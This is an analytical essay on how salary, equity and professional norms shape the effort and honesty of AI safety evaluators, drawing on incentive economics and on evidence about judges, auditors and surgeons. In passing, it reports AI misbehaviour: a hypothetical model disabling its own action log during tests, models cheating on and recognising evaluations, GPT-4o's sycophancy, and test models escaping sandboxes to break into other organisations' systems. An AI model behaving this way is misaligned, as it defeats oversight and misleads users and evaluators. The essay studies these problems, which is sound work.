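# Professional norms and pay incentives in AI safety research

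## The question, and the people and contracts it concerns

AI safety research is work to discover, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the researchers are risk evaluators, whose findings can affect whether a lab trains a model further or releases it. Labs usually pay them a salary plus shares in the company, which may lose value if a finding delays a product. Labs also have difficulty rewarding good work, because they cannot easily tell how well an evaluator has done the job.

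People in other occupations have long faced versions of both difficulties, and researchers have studied how they behave. That evidence bears on whether safety staff work well when pay does not reward it, and whether they report truthfully when others would prefer a different answer.

### What safety researchers do

OpenAI divides the work of its Preparedness team, which deals with the most severe risks, into measurement, mitigation and coordination. The team tracks and predicts what models can do, keeps safeguards and security measures adequate to the threat, and sets the targets that the safeguards must meet. A risk evaluator works mainly on measurement.

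Some measurements test what a model can do, and others test how it behaves. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines a capability assessment as a procedure for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, separates the two kinds of test because a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its developers and users intend. Evaluators also red-team models by trying to get past their safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning.

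Outside organisations do some of the safety testing of AI models, but only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide, by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026).

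One week before the launch of a new model, an evaluator at a frontier lab might find that the standard tests have gone well, but that the model seems to have switched off a log of its own actions in 3 of 300 runs of a long programming task. She cannot make it happen on demand. It may be a real tendency, a defect in the test software or a misreading of an ambiguous instruction.

She has to decide how hard to look. She could accept the standard results or spend the week writing new tests, begging for computing time and pulling colleagues off other work. She also has to decide what to report. She could omit the oddity, put it in an appendix, describe it plainly with her doubts, or recommend a delay that she cannot fully justify.

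OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the update, says that automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good and that a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They had no metric to support this impression, because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. Some of the testers were also more worried about tone and style. The company launched the update, began to withdraw it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

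The testers in that case did speak up, though vaguely, and their managers relied on the data instead. Ordinary use also exposed the fault over a weekend, which made the case easy in that respect. Evaluators who look for rarer and more serious faults cannot count on ordinary use to expose them so quickly.

### Why careful and careless work look alike

Suppose the fault in the example is real and appears in one run in a hundred. A tester who does 50 runs has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.99^50), while one who does 300 runs has about a 5% chance. If both miss it, both will write that they found no fault, and the two statements will look the same.

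A manager can ask for the number of runs, but it is much harder to check whether they were the right ones. A model's test performance depends heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out its abilities with suitable instructions, tools and supporting software. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI evaluation, argues that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which differences in elicitation affected results on some tasks more than differences between versions of a model did. A half-hearted search for dangerous abilities therefore tends to produce a reassuring result.

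A careful tester can still clear a model that later turns out to be dangerous. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. The evaluator must then guess how a model that can detect it is being tested would behave elsewhere. A careless tester can also reach the right answer, if the model they clear turns out to be fine.

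Later events don't reliably sort them out either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that developers often discover unexpected abilities and tendencies only after release. If the launch in the example passes without incident, the fault may have been harmless, or it may not yet have met the conditions that trigger it. If the lab postpones the launch and retrains the model, nobody will learn what would have happened.

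People outside the lab see even less. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz considered a run of incidents in 2026 in which models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Holz writes that nobody outside those labs could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That is slightly too strong for one incident, because Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's models had broken into, detected and contained the intrusion itself. According to Tech Policy Press, it did so five days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own testing.

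A risk evaluation can't be verified the way a computer-checkable mathematical proof can. Tech Policy Press describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and supplied such proofs. Anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes, without knowing how hard anyone worked on them.

Outsiders can still see some signs of care. Several outside evaluators follow a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that has them disclose their working conditions. NPR found one such disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with a model before release but gave it four, although the standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reader can tell from this that the evaluation was short, but only the testers know whether they used the four days well.

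### What the lab can put in a contract

CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of an economics textbook, calls this a problem of hidden actions, or moral hazard. An employer (the principal) wants an employee (the agent) to work hard, the employee would rather not, and the employer cannot observe the effort or could not prove its absence to a court. The required effort therefore cannot go into the contract. The lab can require the evaluator to run a list of tests and deliver a report by Friday, but it cannot write an enforceable clause requiring her to take a slight anomaly seriously.

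An employer might instead write an incentive contract, which ties pay to a measurable result. If only a team's joint output can be measured, the employer can offer a shared bonus, though CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The firm and its employees* points out that this gives each member relatively little reason to work harder. The same chapter describes a more common method, which is to make the job worth keeping, so that an employee who would be much worse off elsewhere has a reason not to be caught slacking. This gives a risk evaluator a reason to work hard only if the lab can catch slack work at least some of the time. The better her job is, the more she also stands to lose by annoying the people who can fire her.

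Her pay is likely to have several parts. A salary is a fixed sum for a period of work. A bonus is an extra payment that depends on, for example, a target, a manager's rating or the company's results. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares. FINRA's *Questions Employees Should Ask About Stock Awards* explains the two common kinds for American employees, options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it pays off only if the shares rise above that price. A restricted stock unit becomes a share without the employee paying for it.

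Equity gives an employee a financial interest in the share price. It normally vests, meaning that she comes to own it gradually as long as she stays, so it also gives her a financial interest in keeping her job. Suppose the evaluator receives 4,800 units that vest evenly over four years, and a share is worth $80. After 18 months she owns 1,800 units. If she resigns or loses her job then, she forfeits the other 3,000, worth $240,000. If she stays and the share price falls by a tenth, her whole grant loses $38,400 in value.

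In January 2026, OpenAI advertised a research post in its safety department with a base salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus equity and, for eligible employees, performance-related bonuses (OpenAI, 2026). Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units require four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, which draws on the company's IPO filing. Reuters' *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026.

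Economists call incentives weak, or low-powered, when pay changes little or not at all with measured results, as with a salary. Equity is harder to classify. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees that September, and hardly any of them could move the share price by working harder, so for most staff, shares resemble a bonus split across a very large team. A risk evaluator may be an exception, because a single report could delay a product.

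### Effort and impartiality

The evaluator can fail by not looking, and she can fail by not telling. Accountants have had to think about this for longer than AI companies have, since an auditor also examines a firm that may not welcome the findings. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, treat the quality of an audit as unobservable and quote a definition that the economist Linda DeAngelo gave in 1981: the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. In symbols,

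P(discovered and reported) = P(discovered) × P(reported, if discovered).

Effort and skill mostly determine the first factor on the right, and impartiality mostly determines the second. An evaluator who finds nine in ten faults but reports only half of those gets 45% of all faults to the people who decide, and so does an evaluator who finds half of the faults and reports nine in ten of those. The lab would need different remedies for the two. More time, better tools or a reward for finding faults might help the second evaluator, but would do little for the first, who already finds most faults but doesn't report enough of them.

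Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Rajgopal and colleagues collected complaints from American regulators and lawsuits about the audits of 294 companies. They counted 200 allegations that auditors failed to gather sufficient evidence and 122 that auditors lacked independence from the client. Most of these ended in settlements, and a single audit could be the subject of several allegations.

DeAngelo's definition needs two adjustments before it fits the evaluator. It counts only missed faults, so a tester who raised the alarm about every model would score perfectly. Impartiality therefore has to rule out exaggeration as well as silence, since an evaluator known for spotting dangers may have reasons to exaggerate. Effort and impartiality also affect each other. An evaluator who expects trouble from a bad result can skip the test and then has nothing to hide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier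 AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators who work inside labs, warns that fear of legal action may lead them to "narrow their testing or soften their conclusions". Narrower testing looks like low effort, although the cause may be partiality. An evaluator can also work hard in a biased way, for example by spending the whole week looking for reasons to think the missing log entries are harmless.

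Evidence about one quality is therefore poor evidence about the other. A study that counts cases closed or papers published can show whether people on a fixed salary keep working, but not whether their conclusions favour whoever pays them. A study of biased conclusions, in turn, doesn't show whether people keep working.

### Four forces and three comparison groups

Four things influence the evaluator during her week. Professional norms are the standards of conduct that members of an occupation learn, hold themselves to and enforce on one another, and they might lead her to keep testing because a competent tester would. Equity means she loses money if bad news lowers the share price. Commercial pressure comes from launch dates, revenue, investors and rivals, and it reaches her through managers and colleagues even if she owns no shares. Reputation is what peers and future employers think of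 her, and in such a small field, many of those employers are labs or evaluators that depend on labs for access.

Little direct evidence exists on how these forces affect risk evaluators, so the best available evidence comes from older occupations. Judges provide the closest test of fixed pay with a secure post. Somebody always wants them to decide differently, and outsiders find the quality of their decisions hard to measure. Scientists, like safety researchers, do open-ended research that may find nothing, and some depend on sponsors with an interest in the result. Engineers are often in the position most similar to an evaluator's, as employees who must say whether their employer's product is safe while a launch date approaches.

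Each group also differs from her in important ways. Judges have no launch date, and most courts bar them from hearing cases in which they have money at stake. Other scientists can often repeat a published experiment, but few people can repeat a test on an unreleased model. An engineer who doubts a bridge can use established calculations and codes, which AI evaluation mostly lacks. People also do not enter these occupations at random. If judges work hard on a fixed salary, that may be because courts appoint people who would work hard anywhere, which economists call a selection effect. A lab that copied the salary but not the method of appointment might get a different result.

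## Why pay for results is kept weak where quality is hard to measure

Courts pay judges a fixed salary, and a lab could pay its risk evaluators the same way. Economists have found good reasons to do this, even though pay for results clearly makes some people work harder. Pay for results makes employees' income depend partly on luck and draws their attention away from work the employer cannot measure. If the employee's job is to give an opinion, even a small reward can change that opinion.

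### The cost of exposing employees to luck

Suppose an employee chooses how much effort, e, to put into a single task. Effort costs her c·e²/2 in money terms, so each further unit is more tiresome than the last, and a larger c makes the cost climb faster. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to her employer, who cannot observe it. The employer sees only a measured result, x = e + ε, where ε is luck or measurement error that averages zero and has variance σ². Her pay is a salary s plus a bonus at the rate b:

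pay = s + b·x

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a linear model of this kind. Another unit of effort earns the employee b, and she would need c·e to make up for the extra work, so she works until e = b/c, and a higher bonus leads to more effort. It also makes her pay depend more on luck, with variance b²σ². If she is risk-averse, she would give up r·b²σ²/2 of her average income to remove this variation, where r measures how strongly she dislikes risk. The employer has to add that amount to her salary, or she won't take the job.

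The best bonus rate is the one that maximises what the two of them gain together:

e − c·e²/2 − r·b²σ²/2, with e = b/c

The salary drops out, since it only moves money from one to the other. Putting b/c in place of e gives b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²σ²/2. This is at its highest where its slope, 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ², equals zero, and so

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

Suppose r = 1 and c = 1. For someone who installs windscreens, the daily count is a good guide to effort, so σ² might be 0.25. The best bonus rate is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. Luck matters far more for an evaluator whose bonus depends on how many serious faults she finds, because some models have none. If σ² is 9, her best rate is 1/10 = 0.1. At the installer's rate, her effort would be 0.8, worth 0.48 after subtracting its cost. But the risk would cost 2.88, so she and the lab would do better with no bonus and no effort.

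Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly does not support the prediction that noisier work carries weaker bonuses. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed eleven studies, mostly of executives. Three found the predicted relationship, three found the opposite and five found neither. Three studies of sharecroppers, who give their landlord part of the crop, also found the opposite, with farmers keeping a larger share where returns were riskier.

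Prendergast's explanation is that employers also know less about the job when conditions are uncertain. A construction company that knows Canada well can give its manager there detailed instructions, check that the manager follows them, and pay a salary. It knows too little about Armenia to do that, so it leaves the decisions to its manager there and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit. This works only if profit is a good measure of the manager's performance, and Prendergast notes that the pattern can reverse where uncertainty makes results easier to distort. An evaluator's managers are worse off than the company is in either country, because they often don't know enough to direct her search and they can't judge it by its results.

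Corgnet and Hernán-González (2019) tested the trade-off in a laboratory workplace. When results became noisier, participants acting as employers raised fixed pay and cut performance pay, in line with the formula. Those acting as workers then produced substantially more, although their incentives were weaker. The formula accounts for a real drawback of bonuses, but it poorly predicts how hard people will work without them.

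### Two tasks and one week

A better argument for weak incentives is that most jobs contain several tasks, and a bonus for one affects how much attention the others get. This argument does not depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom introduce the problem through a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

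The evaluator faces a similar choice in the week before a launch. She has 40 hours to divide between standard tests, which the lab counts, and an open search for faults nobody has thought to test for. Suppose a standard test takes an hour, and each hour of searching has a 3% chance of exposing a serious fault that the standard tests miss. The lab wants 20 hours of each. On a fixed salary, she earns the same however she divides her time, so she does as the lab asks and has a 46% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.97^20).

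Now the lab offers $50 for every standard test. Searching is as tiring as testing but earns her nothing extra, so she gains $50 from each hour she moves to the tests. She runs 40 tests, collects $2,000 and has no chance of finding the fault. Her report looks more thorough than before because it lists twice as many tests.

A smaller bonus does not solve the problem, since even at $1 a test the researcher would gain by moving every hour from the search to the tests. The lab cannot pay her for the search either, because it cannot tell a real search from an idle one. It can only make the tests less attractive, and she will go back to dividing her week as the lab wants only if the bonus is zero.

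Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this result for a contractor who renovates a home. The owner can measure punctuality, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured work, the best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The result is less extreme when the tasks compete less directly for attention. In that case, the best bonus on the measured task is

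b = (B₁ − k·B₂)/(1 + r·m·σ²)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. m, which replaces the c of the simpler formula, is how quickly further measured work becomes more tiresome once the employee has cut back on unmeasured work. Suppose an hour of searching is worth twice as much as an hour of testing, and each extra hour of testing displaces half an hour of searching. The numerator is then 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the best bonus is again zero. But k could also be negative, for instance if running the tests helped the evaluator see where to search. The lab should then pay more for tests than it would if they were her whole job.

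An employer can also divide the job between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the remaining tasks, with weaker incentives. A lab could pay one team by results to run the standard tests and pay another a fixed salary to search for unknown faults. The drawback in AI evaluation is that odd behaviour may first appear during a routine test, and a tester with a quota has little reason to follow it up.

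*Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) reports that studies of real workplaces give the multitask prediction mixed support. Some find that quality falls when employers pay by the piece, while others find that it doesn't. In their own experiment, the researchers hired temporary workers for two days to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. Some earned $9 an hour, and others earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. The workers paid partly by the envelope produced about as much, with better quality.

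Al-Ubaydli and colleagues conclude that the workers did not know how closely anyone would check their work, and thought an employer who counted envelopes would probably inspect them too. An experienced evaluator would probably not assume this, since she knows how little her managers can check. The paper also points out that researchers who can measure quality well tend to study firms whose managers can also measure it and penalise bad work directly. The evidence against the multitask prediction may therefore come mostly from workplaces where the problem is mild.

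### The effort that a salary relies on

The case for a fixed salary depends on the evaluator in the example searching for 20 hours without a bonus. If she did no work without one, a salary would get the lab neither tests nor searching, and the lab might as well pay her for the tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit and need a bonus only to go beyond it. Up to that limit, an employee doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she is willing to divide it as the employer prefers.

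Enjoyment is only one possible source of this effort. Supervision is another, since a lab can require 40 hours at a desk, though it can't require careful thought. Professional norms and career concerns (the wish to impress future employers or peers) may also matter. These sources don't all lead to the same work. Someone who enjoys puzzles may pursue the most interesting fault instead of the most dangerous one, and someone looking for her next job may prefer faults she can publish. A bonus may also make people less willing to work without one, an effect economists call crowding out.

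The assumption that an evaluator doesn't mind how she spends her time could also easily be wrong. If she owns shares in the lab, or her colleagues are waiting for her approval, she may prefer tests that are likely to go well.

### Why a small reward can buy an opinion

A reward can also change what an evaluator reports after she has done the work. Ash and MacLeod (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, observe that contracts for expert opinion generally pay the same whatever the opinion is. An expert can easily change a recommendation, so even a small reward for one answer can greatly distort the decision. They say this is so well known in incentive theory that most writers don't present it as a result, and they trace versions of it to a 1979 paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet.

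In the one-task model, a small bonus produces a small increase in effort, because each further unit of effort is harder for the employee than the last. Recommendations work differently. Once the evaluator has finished her tests, writing "delay" takes no more work than writing "release". If she believes the launch should wait and her pay is the same either way, even a slight preference for honesty is enough to make her recommend delay.

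Now suppose she receives a reward R if the launch goes ahead on time, and that giving her honest opinion is worth h to her in money terms. She will recommend a delay only if h is greater than R. With a reward of $500, every evaluator whose h is below $500 will change her answer. In a doubtful case, h may be quite low, because she can tell herself that the missing log entries are probably harmless. The lab can't offset this by paying $500 for honesty, because only she knows which answer is honest.

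Fixed pay removes a financial reason to change an opinion, but it doesn't supply a reason to be honest. The salary can be high, as long as neither it nor the job depends on which opinion is given.

Some American courts have ignored this advice. Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995) describes hearings in Broward County, Florida, on whether elderly or disabled people were legally competent. The court paid a psychiatrist $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, although the examination was the same. Of the 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993, 570 (95%) ended in a verdict of incapacity. This doesn't show how much the fees mattered, because most of the people who reached a hearing may really have been incapacitated, and Kerr gives no figures from a county with equal fees. The arrangement was still indefensible, because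 nobody could tell whether a finding of incapacity was honest or made for the higher fee.

People will also adjust factual reports when they have a stake in how the reports are used. Bengt Holmström, who co-wrote the multitask paper, began as a planner at a Finnish industrial company, collecting factory data for a computer model to guide investment. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he recalls that the factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. He came to doubt the data and advised the company to give up the project.

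### Measures that reward the wrong thing

Kerr's article, first published in 1975, is mostly about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. In one case, an insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned to pay doubtful claims.

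A lab that judged its evaluators by complaints would make the same mistake. Colleagues complain about a needless delay immediately, but a missed fault may not come to light for months, if ever, so evaluators would learn to clear doubtful models. Doctors in Kerr's account have the opposite bias, because they can be sued for telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong but risk much less by treating a healthy one.

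Holmström gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. After 25 years of work on incentives, he concluded that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for employees and should sometimes not pay for performance at all.

*Pay for Performance* (1991), a broader National Research Council review of the evidence commissioned by the US government's personnel office, found that individual bonuses can improve performance. They are most likely to do so in simple, structured jobs where employees work fairly independently and trust management to set fair goals. In complex jobs with several vague goals, specific targets can lead employees to neglect important duties or distort their work to meet the target. Risk evaluation is a complex job of this kind.

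This National Research Council review was more favourable to performance pay than Ash and MacLeod suggest. They cite it as concluding that the distortions from performance pay outweigh its benefits. The Council found almost no research on merit pay (annual raises that depend on a manager's rating) and called the evidence insufficient. It still inferred, by analogy with other bonus schemes, that merit pay probably improves individual performance. The review is therefore a good source on the dangers of narrow targets in complex jobs, but not for a general case against performance pay.

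### Where piece rates work

The best-known evidence for paying by results comes from Safelite, an American company that installs car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, it moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate that averaged about $20 per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) uses 19 months of records to compare output before and after the change. Output per worker rose by 36% (44% in the version published in 2000), and profits also rose. The same installer fitted about 20% more windscreens than before, and most of the remaining increase in output came from the company getting better at keeping and hiring productive workers.

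This shows that bonuses can work, and it is consistent with the multitask argument because Safelite could measure quality too. A badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon afterwards, and the company knew who had installed it. That installer had to replace it without pay and buy the new glass. Lazear suggests that firms probably keep hourly or monthly pay when measuring output would cost more than it is worth.

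Some work at labs resembles Safelite's. When someone builds test software to a clear specification or repairs a known fault, others may be able to check the result quickly, and bonuses might improve that work. But a missed fault in a model does not reliably show up within days, and nobody can easily trace it to one evaluator's carelessness.

### Managers' ratings, promotion and delayed pay

A lab could avoid crude counts by letting managers award bonuses on their overall judgement. A good manager can notice that an evaluator asks sharp questions, helps colleagues and admits doubt, which a count of tests would miss. The National Research Council found that supervisors can judge overall performance with reasonable consistency, at least in the jobs researchers had studied, which were mostly non-managerial. But supervisors can agree and still be wrong, and they rate more leniently when pay or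 promotion depends on the ratings.

An evaluator's manager has a harder job because careful and careless reports look alike. If the manager is also responsible for the launch date, the bonus may reward convenient answers. Kerr lists a common version of this, in which managers hope to hear bad news early but reward agreement. Subjective bonuses are safer if the person who awards them has no stake in the launch and can read the evaluator's working notes.

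Promotion has an advantage over an annual bonus because it can reflect several years of work, over which good and bad luck partly cancel out. But it also makes colleagues compete, and Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm their cooperation. An evaluator competing with a colleague for promotion has less reason to share a suspicion that the colleague could turn into a discovery.

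Delayed pay has better support in theory. Holmström helped establish the principle that a contract should use extra information if it helps the employer infer more about the employee's actions. This includes information that arrives late, which is partly why he favours longer vesting periods for chief executives. A lab could hold back part of an evaluator's pay for two years and release it only if no serious fault that the evaluator missed had emerged.

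A lab would learn very little from most releases about how careful a tester had been. Suppose that one model in ten has a fault that appears in one run in a hundred. A tester who does 300 runs on each model will clear a faulty one in about 0.5% of all cases, and a careless tester who does 50 runs will do so in about 6%. Even if every missed fault later came to light, the careless tester would have a better than even chance of ten clean releases in a row. A missed fault would be strong evidence of carelessness, since it is about 12 times as likely with the careless tester, but the lab might wait years to see one.

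A penalty for missed faults would also encourage evaluators to raise the alarm about everything, much as the fear of lawsuits encourages doctors to overtreat. The lab would need to penalize false alarms equally, but it could rarely do so fairly, because after postponing a launch it would seldom learn whether the alarm was justified.

### Prizes for confirmed faults

A prize for each fault that other people can reproduce would avoid some of these problems. It would reward the open-ended search that a bonus for standard tests displaces. It would also be harder to abuse than a reward for recommending a delay, since changing a recommendation is much easier than producing a reproducible fault.

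Still, a prize rewards only searching that ends in proof. In the 40-hour example, an evaluator who searched diligently for 20 hours would have a 54% chance of finding and earning nothing. She would earn more by looking for minor faults that she knows how to produce. Investigating the missing log entries, which she can't reproduce on demand, would be a poor use of her time, even though they might matter more than anything else she found that month. The multitask problem would then recur within the search.

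Pay for results can also delay reports. American law lets some whistleblowers collect up to 30% of the value of a fraud, and Kerr objects that this encourages them to wait while the fraud grows. A prize that increased with the severity of a fault could likewise tempt an evaluator to hold back her report until she had a more dramatic demonstration. The lab could reduce the temptation by fixing the amount in advance and paying extra for early reports. Someone who has access to the model and nothing to gain from rejecting the claim would also need to confirm the fault.

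Prizes are better suited to people who have no other duties to neglect. A lab could offer prizes to outside researchers and keep its own evaluators on a salary, following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that is not. The salaried evaluators would still have to decide how much time to spend on an anomaly they cannot reproduce.

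## What professional norms are and how they produce effort

A salaried evaluator who spends a day on an anomaly she can't reproduce earns nothing extra for it. She may do it anyway because she thinks a competent evaluator would, and because she would be embarrassed if another evaluator learned she had let it go. Ash and MacLeod trace this explanation of hard work on flat pay to the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who in 1964 described occupations in which norms of behaviour evolve and people work hard to produce what their peers will judge to be good work.

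### Norms, enjoyment, missions, cultures and codes

A professional norm is partly personal, since members of an occupation hold themselves to it even when alone, and partly social, since they react when a colleague breaks it. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, observe that economists model obedience to the law as a weighing of consequences. This model describes the social part well enough, because a colleague's contempt is a consequence. It fits the personal part less well, because someone who has absorbed a norm often follows it without weighing the consequences.

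Other motives can produce the same conduct as a professional norm, and the motives are easiest to tell apart when only one is present. A freelance translator might be bored by the manual she is translating and indifferent to the machine it describes. She works alone, and her contract has no clause about ambiguous sentences. When she finds one, she still writes to the client instead of guessing, and her only reason is that good translators do so.

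A hobbyist who picks locks on weekends has intrinsic motivation without a norm. He enjoys the puzzle and can stop when it bores him without letting anybody down. A volunteer who stuffs envelopes for a charity probably doesn't enjoy it, and no profession judges her work. She does it because she believes in the charity's mission, and she would leave if the charity changed its aims. Company culture explains why a consultant stays at his desk until eight when everyone around him does, then goes home at five after joining another firm.

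A written code can exist without any of these. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid an accounting scandal, had a 64-page code of ethics, but its board waived the code's conflict-of-interest rules so that the finance director could run partnerships that traded with the company.

In practice, the motives overlap. Many doctors enjoy medicine, believe in their hospital and have a code to follow. The differences show when circumstances change. A translator still follows her profession's norms when she moves to a new client, whereas a consultant drops his firm's habits when he leaves it. Belief in a mission can also work against a norm. An evaluator who is sure that her lab's success would be good for the world has a sincere reason to play down a result that would slow the lab, and only the standards of testing forbid it.

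### Pride in a skill

Ash and MacLeod attribute the simplest explanation to the psychologist Robert White (1959). In their summary, professionals become personally invested in their skills, and the challenge of doing a job well motivates them. An evaluator with this motive would follow up the missing log entries even if nobody were watching, because leaving them unexplained would bother her.

Pride of this kind takes time to acquire. Someone who has spent years learning a craft can tell good work from passable work, and judges herself partly by how well she practices it. A person who learned the job last month may be just as conscientious, but has less sense of what to be proud of.

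It also requires some control over the work. Ash and MacLeod model a judge who prefers important cases and has limited time. Giving the judge more say over which cases to hear raises effort on the important ones and lowers it on the rest. They also cite research by Banerjee and colleagues on police stations in India, where reforms that reduced managers' autonomy made the police less effective. An evaluator whose managers fill every hour with standard tests has no time to do a search she could be proud of. But the model implies that, with more freedom, she would put less care into work she considers unimportant, and she may disagree with the lab about what is important.

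### The judgement of peers

Wilensky's explanation depends on other people seeing what the professional does. In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, Kandel and Lazear (1992) model this idea economically in a team that shares its earnings. If 20 partners split their profits equally and one of them works an extra hour that brings in $100, he receives $5 of it. If he values his free hour at $30, he goes home, and so does everyone else. But if leaving early would cause him embarrassment he would pay $40 to avoid, he stays, and the firm gains $100 without changing his contract.

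Kandel and Lazear distinguish shame from guilt. A partner feels shame only if the others can see what he did. He can feel guilt even when nobody is watching, but it has to be instilled beforehand, as armies do with recruits. They also point out that watching a colleague and showing disapproval takes effort, so the others need a reason to do it. In a partnership, one partner's idleness costs the others money. Colleagues on fixed salaries lose no money when one of them slacks, and will object only if they care about the standard or about what outsiders think of the occupation.

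Peer judgement has an important advantage over an incentive contract because it doesn't require evidence that would satisfy a court, only colleagues who understand the work. Another tester who reads the evaluator's scripts and notes can often tell whether she searched intelligently, even if she found nothing. If her colleagues never read them, for instance because she keeps them on her own computer, they know no more about her search than her manager does.

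Surgeons provide unusually good evidence that comparison with peers can change behaviour. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, studied the introduction of public report cards on heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which compared their patients' death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients had been. Before the cards, a surgeon knew how many of his own patients had died but could not reliably tell whether a colleague would have lost fewer.

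A poor report card could cost a surgeon money, because patients and referring doctors might go elsewhere, and he could also learn from it that he was worse than he had thought. Kolstad separated the two effects by estimating how much the cards changed demand for each surgeon and comparing that with how much new information they gave the surgeon. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information that had no bearing on demand as they did to profit.

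The result doesn't show whether the surgeons were ashamed before their colleagues or privately dismayed, since a published comparison could cause both. It also comes from work with a clear outcome, which surgeons repeat often enough for a death rate to be meaningful. Even in that setting, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that heart surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led providers to select healthier patients, with worse outcomes for sicker ones. Peer comparison on a single number can therefore distort work much as a bonus on that number does, though peers are less easily misled when they read the work itself instead of a ranking.

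Peers' disapproval has more force when they can exclude someone from the profession. A doctor who loses a licence can't practise at another hospital either, so the profession's opinion matters whatever the current employer thinks. Members of an unlicensed occupation have weaker means, such as refusing to publish with, recommend or hire someone. If only the employer can remove people, it can punish an employee for following the norm as easily as for breaking it.

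### Identity and matching

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, propose that people want to act as someone like them should. In their model, an employee who thinks of herself as an insider loses something when she falls short of that ideal, on top of any lost pay. An outsider feels no such loss, so the employer has to pay him more for good results than for bad ones to get the same effort. One of their main examples is West Point, the American military academy, which works hard to make recruits think of themselves as officers.

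In this model, a company can use identity to motivate people just as a profession can. If a lab gets an evaluator to think of herself as one of its own people, she may work very hard. But if she finds something that would embarrass the lab, she has to decide whether she is mainly a tester or mainly an employee. Identity makes her more willing to report the finding only if she sees herself mainly as a tester, which is another reason that training outside the company and friends who work elsewhere matter.

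*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) explains effort by the match between workers and organisations. Some people care about a particular mission, such as a religious school's or an environmental charity's, and organisations that share their mission can get good work out of them with weaker bonuses. Matching requires enough organisations with different missions for people to sort themselves, and missions that don't change. It doesn't require long training or watching colleagues. An employer that changes its aims can lose the effort of people who joined for the old ones. Matching explains effort by belief in a mission rather than by norms, but employers can easily mistake one for the other when they look at a hard-working team.

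### How a reward can weaken the motive it was meant to help

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain how even a modest bonus could do damage where norms already produce effort. Their argument depends on the employer knowing something that the worker doesn't, such as how tedious the job is or how good she is at it. The worker then treats the bonus as a clue to what the employer knows. As Ash and MacLeod put it, the incentive signals that the employer does not trust her.

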